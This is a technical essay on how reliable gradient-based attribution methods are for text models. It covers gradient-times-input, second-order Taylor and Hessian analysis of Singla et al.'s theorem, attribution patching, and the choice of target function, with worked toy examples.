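# The reliability of gradient-based attribution in deep text models

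## How gradients are used to score words and model components

Gradient-based attribution is a family of methods for explaining individual outputs of a neural network. The methods start from a derivative, which measures how much a number at the model's output would change if something earlier in the computation changed slightly. They turn that derivative into an attribution, which is a score for how much one feature contributed to one output. In a text model, the feature being scored may be a word, a fragment of a word, or an internal part of the network such as a neuron. Scoring the training examples that shaped a prediction is a different task with its own methods. One backward pass through the network yields all the scores, so the methods need little computation, which is much of the reason people use them on large models. The reliability of the scores is harder to establish and depends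 on details of the calculation.

According to *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), researchers first developed gradient-based attribution systematically for image classifiers. The derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel gives a saliency map, which shows the pixels to which the score is most sensitive. Because text has no pixels, researchers adapting the methods to language first had to find something in a sentence that they could change by a small amount.

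### From a sentence to one number

A language model splits a sentence into tokens, pieces of text that it reads as one unit. For each token it looks up an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and everything after that is arithmetic on vectors. In a sentiment classifier the arithmetic ends in two raw scores, or logits, one for "positive" and one for "negative". In a model that generates text it ends in one logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits $z_i$ into probabilities, and the loss $L$ measures how little probability the model gave to a chosen label $y$:

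$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad L = -\log p_y.$$

Gradient methods differentiate a single number, the target function $F$, which can be a logit, a log-probability, the loss, or the margin between two logits. The choice matters because a word can raise the logit of "positive" and still lower that label's probability, if it raises the logit of "negative" by more. Margins avoid this problem. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses a typical margin, the log-odds of HIGH against LOW risk, after summing the probabilities of each answer's spelling variants. When the target is the loss, it also requires a choice of label. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, use the model's predicted label, even when it is wrong, because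 they want to explain what the model did.

Generated text complicates the choice further, since each token is an output at one step and an input at the next. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". Suppose the target is the log-probability of "noir". If every earlier token can receive a score, much of the total goes to "Le chien est", which helps predict the next word. If only the prompt can receive scores, "black" scores highest. Both results are correct for the set of tokens being scored. Nguyen proposes that anyone who publishes such scores should state the target, the output, the generation process, the eligible features and whatever the calculation holds fixed.

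### From a gradient to a score

The gradient of $F$ with respect to the embedding $e_k$ of token $k$ is the vector

$$g_k = \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_k},$$

with one entry for each coordinate of the embedding. Each entry is the rate at which $F$ changes as that coordinate changes. The embedding is the earliest point at which this makes sense, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding*, point out: tokens are discrete, and nothing lies a hundredth of the way from "superb" to "slow".

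That leaves a whole vector per token where a reader wants one number. One way to shrink it is to take its length, the gradient norm:

$$\lVert g_k \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j g_{k,j}^2}.$$

*Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), which looks for hidden triggers planted in text classifiers, uses this score with the logit of the predicted class as its target. Zhang and colleagues leave out the square root, which changes the scores but not their ranking. The norm measures how sensitive the output is to a token, but because it is never negative, it doesn't show whether the token pushed the output up or down.

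The other common score, gradient times input, keeps the direction. It is the dot product of the gradient with the embedding itself:

$$s_k = g_k \cdot e_k = \sum_j g_{k,j}\, e_{k,j}.$$

When the target is a logit or margin, a positive score marks a token that supports the prediction and a negative score marks counter-evidence. The signs flip when the target is the loss, because a lower loss means a more confident prediction, so Han and colleagues define their score as $-\nabla_{e_k} L \cdot e_k$. They then rescale the scores so that the absolute values add up to one in each sentence, which means that scores from different sentences can't be compared directly. A score's name can also be misleading. The quantity that Zhang and colleagues call "Grad\*Input" squares each product before summing, which removes the sign.

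### A two-word classifier

A toy model shows what the two scores measure. Suppose a sentiment classifier reads the two-word review "superb, slow", and each word has an embedding of just two numbers. The margin, the positive logit minus the negative one, is a plain sum:

$$m = w \cdot e_{\text{superb}} + w \cdot e_{\text{slow}}, \qquad w = (1, 2).$$

| Word | Embedding | Contribution to the margin | Gradient of the margin | Gradient norm | Gradient times input |
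| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| superb | (2, 1) | +4 | (1, 2) | 2.24 | +4 |
| slow | (1, −1) | −1 | (1, 2) | 2.24 | −1 |

The margin is 3, which the softmax turns into a probability of about 95% for "positive". Gradient times input recovers both words' contributions exactly, 4 for "superb" and −1 for "slow". Deletion confirms these values, since replacing the embedding of "superb" with zeros lowers the margin from 3 to −1, and doing the same for "slow" raises it from 3 to 4.

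The gradient norm correctly gives both words the same score, since the margin is equally sensitive to a small change in either embedding. But a reader who took the norm for a contribution would conclude that the two words mattered equally, and couldn't tell from the scores that one raises the margin and the other lowers it.

Gradient times input is exact here because the model is linear. Its slope stays the same as a word's embedding goes from its actual value to zero. Real language models aren't linear, so for them the score is an estimate.

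### What a first-order estimate leaves out

The Taylor expansion makes the estimate precise. Let $x$ be all the embeddings of a sentence strung together into one long vector, and let $\delta$ be some change to them. Then

$$F(x+\delta) = F(x) + \nabla F(x)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + R(\delta).$$

$F(x)$ is the current value of the target, and $\nabla F(x)\cdot\delta$ is the first-order term, which needs only the gradient. The second-order term is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives $\partial^2 F/\partial x_i \partial x_j$ and describes how the gradient changes, or curvature. The remainder $R(\delta)$ contains all terms of third order and above. In *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) write out this expansion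 for a classifier's loss and observe that the usual saliency methods stop after the first-order term.

If $\delta$ sets token $k$'s embedding to zero and leaves the others unchanged, the first-order term is $-g_k \cdot e_k$. The gradient-times-input score $s_k$ is therefore a first-order estimate of how far the target would fall if the token's embedding were set to zero.

Hessian entries that pair two coordinates of the same token describe how that token's gradient changes as its embedding changes, while entries that pair coordinates of different tokens describe interactions. In "not good", the effect of "good" depends on whether "not" is present, and a sum of separate word scores has no term for that dependence. In the two-word classifier, every entry of the margin's Hessian is zero, and so is the remainder.

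Han and colleagues describe gradients as locally faithful by construction. For very small changes, this is true by the definition of a derivative, but the definition does not guarantee faithfulness for a change as large as erasing a whole embedding. One response to this gap is Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one. Another is to compute the second-order term.

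### Hessian-vector products

That second option sounds expensive. A sentence of 20 tokens with 768 numbers in each embedding has 15,360 coordinates, and its Hessian has about 236 million entries. But the second-order term doesn't need the matrix. It needs $H\delta$, a vector of the same length as the gradient, and then one dot product with $\delta$. The Hessian multiplied by a single vector $v$ is a Hessian-vector product, and Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, showed how to compute it without ever forming $H$. He starts from the fact that $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves in the direction $v$:

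$$Hv = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\nabla F(x + r v) - \nabla F(x)}{r}.$$

Pearlmutter differentiates the equations of the gradient calculation along $v$, which gives the exact rate at which the gradient changes in that direction. Estimating this rate by subtracting the gradients at two nearby points gives only an approximation, which suffers from rounding error because the two gradients are nearly identical.

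Modern software offers another exact way to compute the product of the Hessian and a vector $v$. It computes the gradient $g$ while recording the operations that produce it, forms the number $g \cdot v$, and backpropagates from that number. For example, the gradient of $F = x_1 x_2$ is $(x_2, x_1)$. With $v = (1, 0)$, the product $g \cdot v$ is $x_2$, whose gradient is $(0, 1)$, the first column of the Hessian. Backpropagating from one number takes a small fixed multiple of the work of computing it, however many inputs there are, so the second differentiation takes roughly as much work as the first.

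The time a Hessian-vector product takes relative to a gradient varies in practice. A benchmark on ICLR Blogposts, a site attached to the ICLR machine learning conference, found that a full Hessian-vector product took two to three times as long as a gradient in the JAX library. In the then-current version of PyTorch, it took four to five times as long for BERT, a widely used text model. These timings are for derivatives with respect to a network's weights. Derivatives with respect to internal activations matter more for attribution, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that computing them took 2.8 times as long as a single backward pass on a model with 410 million parameters.

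### Scoring the inside of a model

The same calculation can also score activations, the intermediate vectors that a transformer computes between the embeddings and the logits. These include the outputs of neurons, the outputs of attention heads, which move information between token positions, and the residual stream, the running total at each position to which every layer adds. Backpropagation passes through all of these on its way to the embeddings, so it produces their gradients without extra computation. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) lists "layer gradient × activation" as a separate method, but it is gradient times input applied to a hidden layer. The clinical risk study applies the same idea to the residual stream, giving each token a score at each layer that is positive for a push towards HIGH and negative for a push towards LOW.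 The study presents the resulting maps as an illustration and makes no statistical claim about them.

Multiplying the gradient by the activation estimates how the model's output would change if the component's output were zero. Zero is often an odd baseline for an internal component. An attention head that adds the same large vector to every sentence can get a high score without doing anything specific to the current one. Researchers who study model internals therefore tend to compare two inputs that differ in one detail.

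Nanda's *Attribution Patching* works through a standard case. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which a model should complete with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the right answer becomes "John". The target is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Let $a$ be the activation of some component on the corrupted prompt and $a + \delta$ its activation on the clean one. The aim is to measure how much of the switch from "John" back to "Mary" this component can cause alone.

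| | Activation patching | Attribution patching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Procedure | Run the corrupted prompt, swap in the clean activation, let the rest of the model run on | Take the gradient of the target on the corrupted prompt and multiply it by $\delta$ |
| Result | $F(a+\delta) - F(a)$ | $\nabla_a F \cdot \delta$ |
| What the result is | The measured effect of the swap | A first-order estimate of that effect |
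| Cost | One forward pass for every activation tested | Two forward passes and one backward pass for all activations together |

Attribution patching is the first-order term of the Taylor expansion, with an activation in place of the embeddings. Gradient times input is the same estimate with zero as the replacement value and the sign reversed, so a fall in the target counts as positive. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses that sign convention for internal components too, multiplying the gradient on the original input by the original activation minus the one from the contrasting input. Putting a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while putting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the answer breaks without it.

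Nanda estimates that for GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, attribution patching scores every attention head at every position about 30,000 times faster than patching each one separately. He recommends it for exploration, to produce a shortlist to check with real patches. False positives do little harm because the real patches rule them out. Missed components are a bigger problem because they never reach the shortlist, and Arora and colleagues warn that gradients can fail to identify parts of a model that have a causal effect. The estimate is inaccurate when the layers after a component respond to the patch in a strongly nonlinear way.

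Even perfect estimates of single swaps would miss interactions between components, which can back each other up or cancel each other out. A complete causal account would have to test every combination of components, which, according to Arora and colleagues, would take $2^n$ forward passes for $n$ components.

### Faithful, stable, plausible

Attributions can be judged by several separate criteria, and much of the confusion in this literature comes from conflating them. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what actually drives the model's output. Plausibility is how reasonable it looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction of reoffending together with an explanation. A convincing but false explanation may leave the judge worse off than no explanation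 at all.

An explanation of the two-word classifier can be plausible but unfaithful. Suppose someone explains the classifier's margin of 3 by scoring "superb" 3 and "slow" 0. The scores add up to the margin, and many readers would accept that "slow" is a neutral word. But deleting "slow" raises the margin by 1, so the explanation is unfaithful. In a large model, no one can look up the true contributions this way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers therefore measure faithfulness through proxies, which each make their own assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

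Human approval is not a usable proxy for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with explanations doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though every highlight would misrepresent the model.

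An explanation is stable if it changes little when something that shouldn't matter changes. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes two tests of stability. One compares the scores before and after perturbing the input, and the other compares the model's scores with those of a smaller model trained to imitate it. The survey treats high consistency on either test as a sign of faithfulness. This seems too generous to me, because a method could pass both tests perfectly without explaining anything, by always giving the first word a score of 1 and every other word 0.

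Low consistency is also ambiguous. Comparing a model with an imitator relies on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If the imitator reaches the same answers through different reasoning, faithful scores should differ between the two models. Perturbing the input causes a similar problem in text, because the smallest possible edit replaces a whole token and may change what the model computes.

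Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as binary. Any explanation is an approximation that loses information, so there will always be an input on which it fails. They would rather researchers measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and say when that is enough for the intended use.

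## When the second-order term of the loss changes an explanation

Computing the second-order term takes extra work, so it helps to know when it changes the explanation. Singla and colleagues proved that, for networks built from piecewise linear parts, the second-order explanation looks the same as the first-order one when the model is confident and chooses among many classes. They ran their tests only on images, but the formula behind their theorem also applies to text classifiers, where it has consequences they did not work out.

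### The Hessian of a piecewise linear network

A ReLU unit passes on its input when the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. A network made of such units and weighted sums is piecewise linear, which means that it divides the space of inputs into regions and that every logit is a linear function of the input inside each region. Near a given input $x$, the vector of logits is

$$z = W^{\top}x + b,$$

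where the column $W_i$ is the gradient of logit $i$ with respect to the input. Since the logits are linear, all the curvature of the loss within a region comes from the softmax and the logarithm.

Let $y$ be the vector with a 1 for the label and 0 for every other class. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is $p - y$, so the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the input:

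$$g = W(p - y).$$

Only $p$ in this expression depends on $x$. The derivative of $p_i$ with respect to $z_j$ is $p_i - p_i^2$ when $i = j$ and $-p_i p_j$ otherwise, and these entries form the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$. A second use of the chain rule then gives the formula that Singla and colleagues derive:

$$H = W\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\right)W^{\top}.$$

They prove that $H$ has no negative eigenvalues by comparing each diagonal entry of the middle matrix with the other entries in its row. There is also a more direct argument. Take any direction $v$ and let $u_i = W_i \cdot v$ be the rate at which logit $i$ changes along it. Then

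$$v^{\top}Hv = \sum_i p_i u_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i u_i\Big)^2,$$

which is the variance of the rates $u_i$ when each class has weight $p_i$. A variance can't be negative, so the loss never curves downwards inside a region. The expression also shows where the curvature is large: in directions that affect the likely classes differently. A change that raises all the logits equally leaves the probabilities alone and meets no curvature.

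For image classifiers, the formula makes the Hessian manageable. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 numbers, so $H$ has about 23 billion entries, but its rank is at most the number of classes. Singla and colleagues could therefore compute its eigenvalues from a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, in about 4.2 seconds on one graphics card. The shortcut is less useful for language models, where the classes are the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary. A short sentence can have fewer embedding coordinates than the vocabulary has tokens, so the matrix with one row per class could be larger than the Hessian it replaces, a problem that Hessian-vector products avoid.

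### Two explanations from one optimisation

Singla and colleagues define an explanation as the change $\Delta$ to the input that raises the loss the most, minus a penalty for the size of the change. The first-order version uses the linear approximation of the loss,

$$\max_{\Delta}\; g\cdot\Delta - \lambda_2\lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2,$$

and the second-order version adds the Hessian term,

$$\max_{\Delta}\; g\cdot\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}H\Delta - \lambda_2\lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2.$$

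The absolute values of the entries of the best $\Delta$ are the scores that form the saliency map. The full method has another penalty that makes it select groups of features, but Singla and colleagues set this to zero when they isolate the effect of the Hessian. Like the gradient norm, the scores measure sensitivity, not how much a feature contributed. Singla and colleagues argue against multiplying the scores by the input because large input values can then dominate the map.

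Setting each derivative to zero gives the two solutions:

$$\Delta_1 = \frac{g}{2\lambda_2}, \qquad \Delta_2 = (2\lambda_2 I - H)^{-1}g.$$

The first-order map is the gradient on another scale. The second-order map also rescales the gradient, but by a different factor along each eigenvector of the Hessian $H$. For a gradient component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $h$, the first-order solution divides by $2\lambda_2$ and the second-order solution divides by the smaller number $2\lambda_2 - h$. The second-order map therefore puts more weight on directions in which the loss curves strongly. If the whole gradient lies along one eigenvector, every entry grows by the same factor and the two maps look identical.

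The penalty has to be strong enough for a maximum to exist. $\lambda_2$ must exceed $h_{\max}/2$, where $h_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H$, because otherwise the quadratic gain in loss grows at least as fast as the penalty.

### Why confidence and many classes make the maps agree

The theorem concerns a classifier with $c$ classes that gives its predicted class a probability of $1-(c-1)\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is tiny. As $c$ grows and $c\epsilon$ stays close to zero, the second-order map becomes parallel to the first-order one.

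The proof assumes that every class other than the label has the same probability $\epsilon$, which is much stronger than assuming high confidence. With 1,000 classes and 99% on the label, each of the other 999 classes would get about 0.001%. Given a photo of a husky, a real classifier would probably put most of the remaining 1% on wolves and other dogs.

With an even remainder the calculation is short. If terms in $\epsilon^2$ are dropped, the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$ has one eigenvalue of $c\epsilon$, one of zero, and $c-2$ eigenvalues of $\epsilon$. The eigenvector for $c\epsilon$ is proportional to $(1-c, 1, \dots, 1)$. The vector $p-y$ is $\epsilon(1-c, 1, \dots, 1)$, so it points the same way. Multiplying $p-y$ by $W$ gives the gradient. For large $c$ the dominant eigenvalue dwarfs each of the others, and keeping it alone gives

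$$H \approx \frac{g\,g^{\top}}{\epsilon(c-1)}.$$

This matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue, and $g$ is its eigenvector. The second-order solution is then a multiple of $g$.

Singla and colleagues checked how quickly the approximation becomes accurate by simulating a linear model with random weights. In one run, they fixed the label's probability at 0.9999 and increased the number of classes from 10 to 1,000. In another, they kept 100 classes and lowered $\epsilon$ from 0.005 to 0.000001, which raised the label's probability from about 50% to almost 100%. The error fell quickly in both runs. But the simulation gave all the other classes equal probabilities, so it doesn't test the assumption that they are equal.

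### The test on images

The main experiment used 1,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set and ResNet-50, an image classifier whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs. Singla and colleagues computed both maps for each image, scaled them to the same length and plotted the difference between them against the model's confidence. The maps were nearly the same at high confidence and differed considerably at low confidence. The pattern was similar on SE-ResNet-50, which contains sigmoid functions and so isn't piecewise linear.

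This evidence comes from images and shows whether the two maps differ, not which is better. Singla and colleagues conjecture that the second-order map is more faithful when confidence is low, because it accounts for the model's curvature, but they did not test this. They compared their maps with those of other methods for plausibility, judging by eye whether each map highlighted the predicted object and left out the background.

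Another difficulty comes from the penalty. Singla and colleagues set $\lambda_2 = h_{\max}/2 + c_1$ and give $c_1$ as 10, although their appendix lists a "threshold" of 20 for $\lambda_2$ in this experiment. With $c_1 = 10$, the second-order map can enlarge the most curved direction relative to a flat one by a factor of at most

$$\frac{h_{\max} + 2c_1}{2c_1} = 1 + \frac{h_{\max}}{20}.$$

If $h_{\max}$ is far below 20, this factor is close to 1 and the two maps agree, whatever the Hessian's eigenvectors are. As the label's probability approaches 1, every entry of $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$ falls towards zero, and so does $h_{\max}$. The maps may therefore agree at high confidence because the Hessian lines up with the gradient, as the theorem says, or because the Hessian is too small to matter next to the constant. The plot is consistent with both explanations, but an experiment that set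 $c_1$ to a fixed fraction of $h_{\max}$ could distinguish them.

Singla and colleagues report that above some threshold the constant has little effect on the map. An overly large constant would produce the same result, since both maps would be close to the plain gradient. The differences at low confidence suggest that a constant of 10 isn't large enough to hide the Hessian's effect on every image.

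$h_{\max}$ can vary widely, as measurements on another network show. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) measured the largest eigenvalue in absolute value on 3,200 ImageNet images with Swin, a transformer for images, in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. The average was about a million for an ordinarily trained model, with a standard deviation ten times as large. For two versions trained to resist adversarial changes to the image, the average was below 1. A constant of 10 would hardly matter for an eigenvalue of a million, but it would limit the extra stretch to 4% for an eigenvalue of 0.8.

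### What the formula implies for text

Singla and colleagues leave the case of few classes open. For two classes, their formula settles it. If $p$ now stands for the label's probability, the gradient is $(1-p)(W_2 - W_1)$ and the Hessian is $p(1-p)(W_2-W_1)(W_2-W_1)^{\top}$, so

$$H = \frac{p}{1-p}\,g\,g^{\top}.$$

In a piecewise linear sentiment classifier, the gradient is exactly an eigenvector of the Hessian at every level of confidence, so the gradient map and the second-order map are always parallel. The second-order map therefore can't change which words look most sensitive, even if the model is split 50–50.

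With three classes the maps can differ. Suppose the probabilities are $(0.5, 0.4, 0.1)$, the first class is the label, and the input is simply the three logits, so that $W$ is the identity matrix. The formula gives

$$g = (-0.5,\ 0.4,\ 0.1), \qquad Hg = (-0.21,\ 0.192,\ 0.018).$$

The cosine between these vectors is about 0.99, where 1 means they are parallel. The Hessian barely changes the gradient's direction, even though the confidence is low and there are few classes.

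This is a mild case because each class responds to its own input with the same strength. Now keep the probabilities but give the input two features. The first raises the second class's logit at a rate of 1, the second raises the third class's logit at a rate of 4, and neither affects the label's logit. The gradient is $(0.4, 0.4)$, so the first-order map scores the features equally. But $Hg$ is $(0.032, 0.512)$, and its cosine with $g$ is only 0.75. How much of that difference reaches the second-order map depends on the constant:

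| Map | Score of second feature divided by score of first |
| --- | --- |
| First-order | 1.00 |
| Second-order, $c_1 = 10$ | 1.06 |
| Second-order, $c_1 = 1$ | 1.64 |
| Second-order, $c_1 = 0.1$ | 20.7 |

The constant also depends on the units of the input. If all the logit gradients were ten times as large, the Hessian would be a hundred times as large, and $c_1 = 10$ would give a ratio of 20.7 instead of 1.06.

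A general version of the formula shows where the disagreement comes from. Call the classes other than the label its rivals, and let $q_j = p_j/(1-p)$ be rival $j$'s share of the remaining probability. Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the rivals' logit gradients, with the shares $q_j$ as weights. The Hessian then splits exactly into two parts:

$$H = \frac{p}{1-p}\,g\,g^{\top} + (1-p)\,C.$$

The first part lies along the gradient, so it can't change the map. Only $C$ can, and it measures how differently the rivals respond to the input. With two classes there is only one rival, and $C$ is zero. With many equally likely rivals whose gradients point in unrelated directions, $C$ is small in every direction, and the theorem's conclusion holds.

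High confidence alone doesn't have this effect, because both parts of the Hessian shrink in proportion to $1-p$ as the label's probability $p$ approaches 1. If $p$ increases from 50% to 98% in the two-feature example, with the remaining probability still split 4 to 1, the cosine between $g$ and $Hg$ rises only from 0.75 to 0.85.

A large number of classes isn't enough either. If half the rival classes share one gradient and the other half share a different one, they behave like two rival classes however many there are. The proof drops the smaller eigenvalues before multiplying by $W$, which is safe for the random weights in the simulation but not in general when many classes have similar gradients.

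Next-token prediction has many classes, but it often doesn't meet the theorem's other conditions. After "She poured a cup of", a model might give "tea" and "coffee" 30% each and spread the remaining 40% over 400 other tokens. With the logits as the input and "tea" as the label, the direction of greatest curvature is the contrast between "tea" and "coffee". The cosine between this direction and the gradient is 0.93, so a second-order map with a small constant would give more weight to that contrast and less to the other tokens. In a real model, $W$ could make the difference much larger or smaller. The theorem doesn't show that the gradient and second-order maps will agree on such a prediction.

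### When the maps agree but the estimate is wrong

Two attribution maps can be parallel and both be poor predictors of the effect of removing a word. The two-word classifier for "superb, slow" shows this because it has two classes and a linear margin, so the Hessian can't change its map. At the margin of 3, the loss is 0.049. The table compares the Taylor estimates with the true effect of replacing each word's embedding with zeros.

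| Deleted word | Actual change in loss | First-order estimate | Second-order estimate | Actual change in margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| superb | +1.265 | +0.190 | +0.551 | −4 |
| slow | −0.030 | −0.047 | −0.025 | +1 |

For "superb", the first-order estimate captures 15% of the change in loss and the second-order estimate captures 44%. The loss is nearly flat at the starting point, where it rises at a rate of only 0.047 per unit decrease in the margin. When the margin reaches −1, the rate is 0.73. The gradient at the starting point does not reflect that increase in the rate, and the second-order term accounts for only part of it.

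The relative sizes are also wrong. According to the first-order estimates, deleting "superb" matters 4 times as much as deleting "slow", but the actual changes in loss differ by a factor of about 42.

This error comes entirely from the loss, not from how the classifier combines the words, because gradient times input is exact when the margin is the target. A researcher who finds a large second-order correction should therefore check whether it comes from the model or the loss.

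Interactions need the same check. The classifier adds the contributions of "superb" and "slow", but the loss is a curved function of their sum, which makes the words appear to interact. Deleting both words raises the loss by 0.645, while the changes from deleting each one separately add up to 1.234. The Hessian of the loss also has nonzero entries that pair coordinates of "superb" with coordinates of "slow".

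### Choosing the target function

Some choices of target affect only the scale of the scores. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, compare the loss $L = -\log p$ with the negative log-odds, $L_{\text{odds}} = -\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Their gradients satisfy

$$\nabla L = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{odds}}.$$

Yu and colleagues study training examples, but the identity also holds for derivatives with respect to the input. The gradient of the log-probability is $-\nabla L$, and the gradient of the probability itself is $-p\nabla L$. At any given input, all four gradients lie along the same line, so ranking the features by gradient magnitude gives the same order for each.

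The gradient's scale matters when comparing inputs. At 95% confidence, the gradient of the loss is about a twentieth of the gradient of the log-odds, and at 99.9% it is a thousandth. Srinivas and Fleuret point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) that noise left over from training can easily dominate such small gradients.

Experiments on image classifiers fit the identity. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) reports preliminary tests in which, with a few exceptions, probabilities and log-probabilities gave heatmaps with no noticeable difference. On a language model, however, Nguyen found a large difference. He scored the prompt tokens for 120 questions using both log-probability and probability, and the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.47, where 1 means identical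 orders. He used Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path. The factor $p$ changes along that path, so the two averages weight the same gradients differently and need not be parallel.

The gradient of a single logit is instead $W_y$, the label's own column, which contains nothing about the competing labels. Srinivas and Fleuret show that this gradient can be badly misleading. If a network adds the same function $r(x)$ to every logit, the softmax cancels it, so the probabilities, the loss and the gradient of the loss stay the same for every input. But the gradient of each logit changes by $\nabla r(x)$, which can be anything.

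Suppose the two-word classifier's positive logit equals the margin and its negative logit is always zero. Adding five times the first coordinate of the embedding of "slow" to both logits raises the gradient-times-input score of "slow" for the positive logit from −1 to +4, because that coordinate is 1. "Slow" then appears to support a positive review exactly as much as "superb" does, although the classifier's predictions stay the same on every input.

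*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows the effect in an image classifier. After the alteration, heatmaps from logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image whichever class the network had assigned, while heatmaps from the probabilities didn't change.

Srinivas and Fleuret also show that the loss can be manipulated. Adding a sine wave with a tiny amplitude $\epsilon$ and a high frequency $m$ changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$, but it can change the gradient by as much as $m\epsilon$ in each coordinate, which can be large. The second derivative can change by up to $m^2\epsilon$, so second-order scores are even more vulnerable. Unlike shifting the logits, adding the wave slightly changes the predictions.

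These are constructed networks, and ordinary training may not produce anything like them. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why logit gradients usually look sensible if they could be arbitrary. They hypothesise that logits also carry information about what typical inputs of a class look like. They trained versions of an image classifier that modelled typical images better or worse, and used each version's gradients to choose the least relevant pixels. When they removed those pixels, gradients from the better versions explained the original classifier's behaviour better than its own gradients did. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses logit gradients to explain a particular model's decisions, and Srinivas and Fleuret advise against doing so.

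*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), by contrast, reports that gradient-based methods localised features better when they explained logits than when they explained probabilities, though their performance fluctuated with the choice. Both findings can be true, because explaining a logit avoids the vanishing gradients of a confident prediction but makes the attribution misleading to the extent that the network adds something irrelevant to all its logits.

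In language models the missing rivals are a practical problem. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) writes out the gradient of the loss at the output of an attention head, considering only the head's direct effect on the logits:

$$-(1-p)\,u_{y} + \sum_{v\neq y} p_v\,u_v,$$

where $u_v$ is the direction that raises the logit of token $v$. The paper calls the first term dominant. But the weights in the sum also add up to $1-p$, so the second term is smaller only if the rivals' directions partly cancel or are short. If a single rival holds most of the remaining probability, the two terms can be about the same size, and a score that uses only the answer's logit omits half the story. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) acknowledges such an omission in its own method, which stops at the logit and misses components that work by suppression.

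The difference between two logits avoids both the shift and the vanishing gradient. Arora and colleagues trained their attribution method with three different losses and found that the logit difference generally worked better than cross-entropy or a soft measure of accuracy. Their default evaluation also uses logit differences, which may have favoured that loss. The table lists the properties of each target within one linear region.

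| Target function | Gradient | Does a shift of all logits change it? | Hessian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | $g$ | No | $H$ |
| Log-probability | $-g$ | No | $-H$ |
| Probability | $-p\,g$ | No | $p(gg^{\top} - H)$ |
| Log-odds | $-g/(1-p)$ | No | $-C$ |
| One logit | $W_y$ | Yes | 0 |
| Margin over rival $r$ | $W_y - W_r$ | No | 0 |

The margin explains only why a model gave "tea" a higher probability than "coffee", while the log-odds explain the probability of "tea" relative to all the alternatives combined. The two are the same for a two-class model. For a generated token, someone has to choose the rival, and a different rival can give different attribution scores.

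### Curvature in the logits themselves

The zeros in that table depend on the network being piecewise linear, and transformers aren't. Attention multiplies activations by weights that the model computes from other activations, using a softmax of its own. Layer normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its spread. Many models also replace ReLU with a smooth curve such as GELU. Each of these bends the logits, which adds a term to the Hessian of the loss:

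$$H = W\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\right)W^{\top} + \sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,\nabla^2 z_i.$$

Here $W$ contains the logit gradients at the current input, and $\nabla^2 z_i$ is the Hessian of logit $i$. The new term can have negative eigenvalues and need not align with the gradient. The two-class result therefore no longer holds, and a sentiment classifier built on a transformer can have a second-order map that differs from its gradient. The margin also has curvature, so choosing it as the target removes the error due to the loss but not the error due to the model.

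The result on SE-ResNet-50 is only limited reassurance. The network's sigmoids make its logits curved, and the maps still agreed at high confidence. But the weights $p_i - y_i$ approach zero as the label's probability approaches 1, so unless the logits are very strongly curved, the fixed constant in the penalty could again explain the agreement.

In a ReLU network, a first-order estimate of the effect of erasing a whole word can be inaccurate even when the curvature at the input is zero. Erasing the word's embedding can move the input across many linear regions, and the local weights $W$ can change abruptly at each border. The Hessian inside the starting region doesn't reflect those changes.

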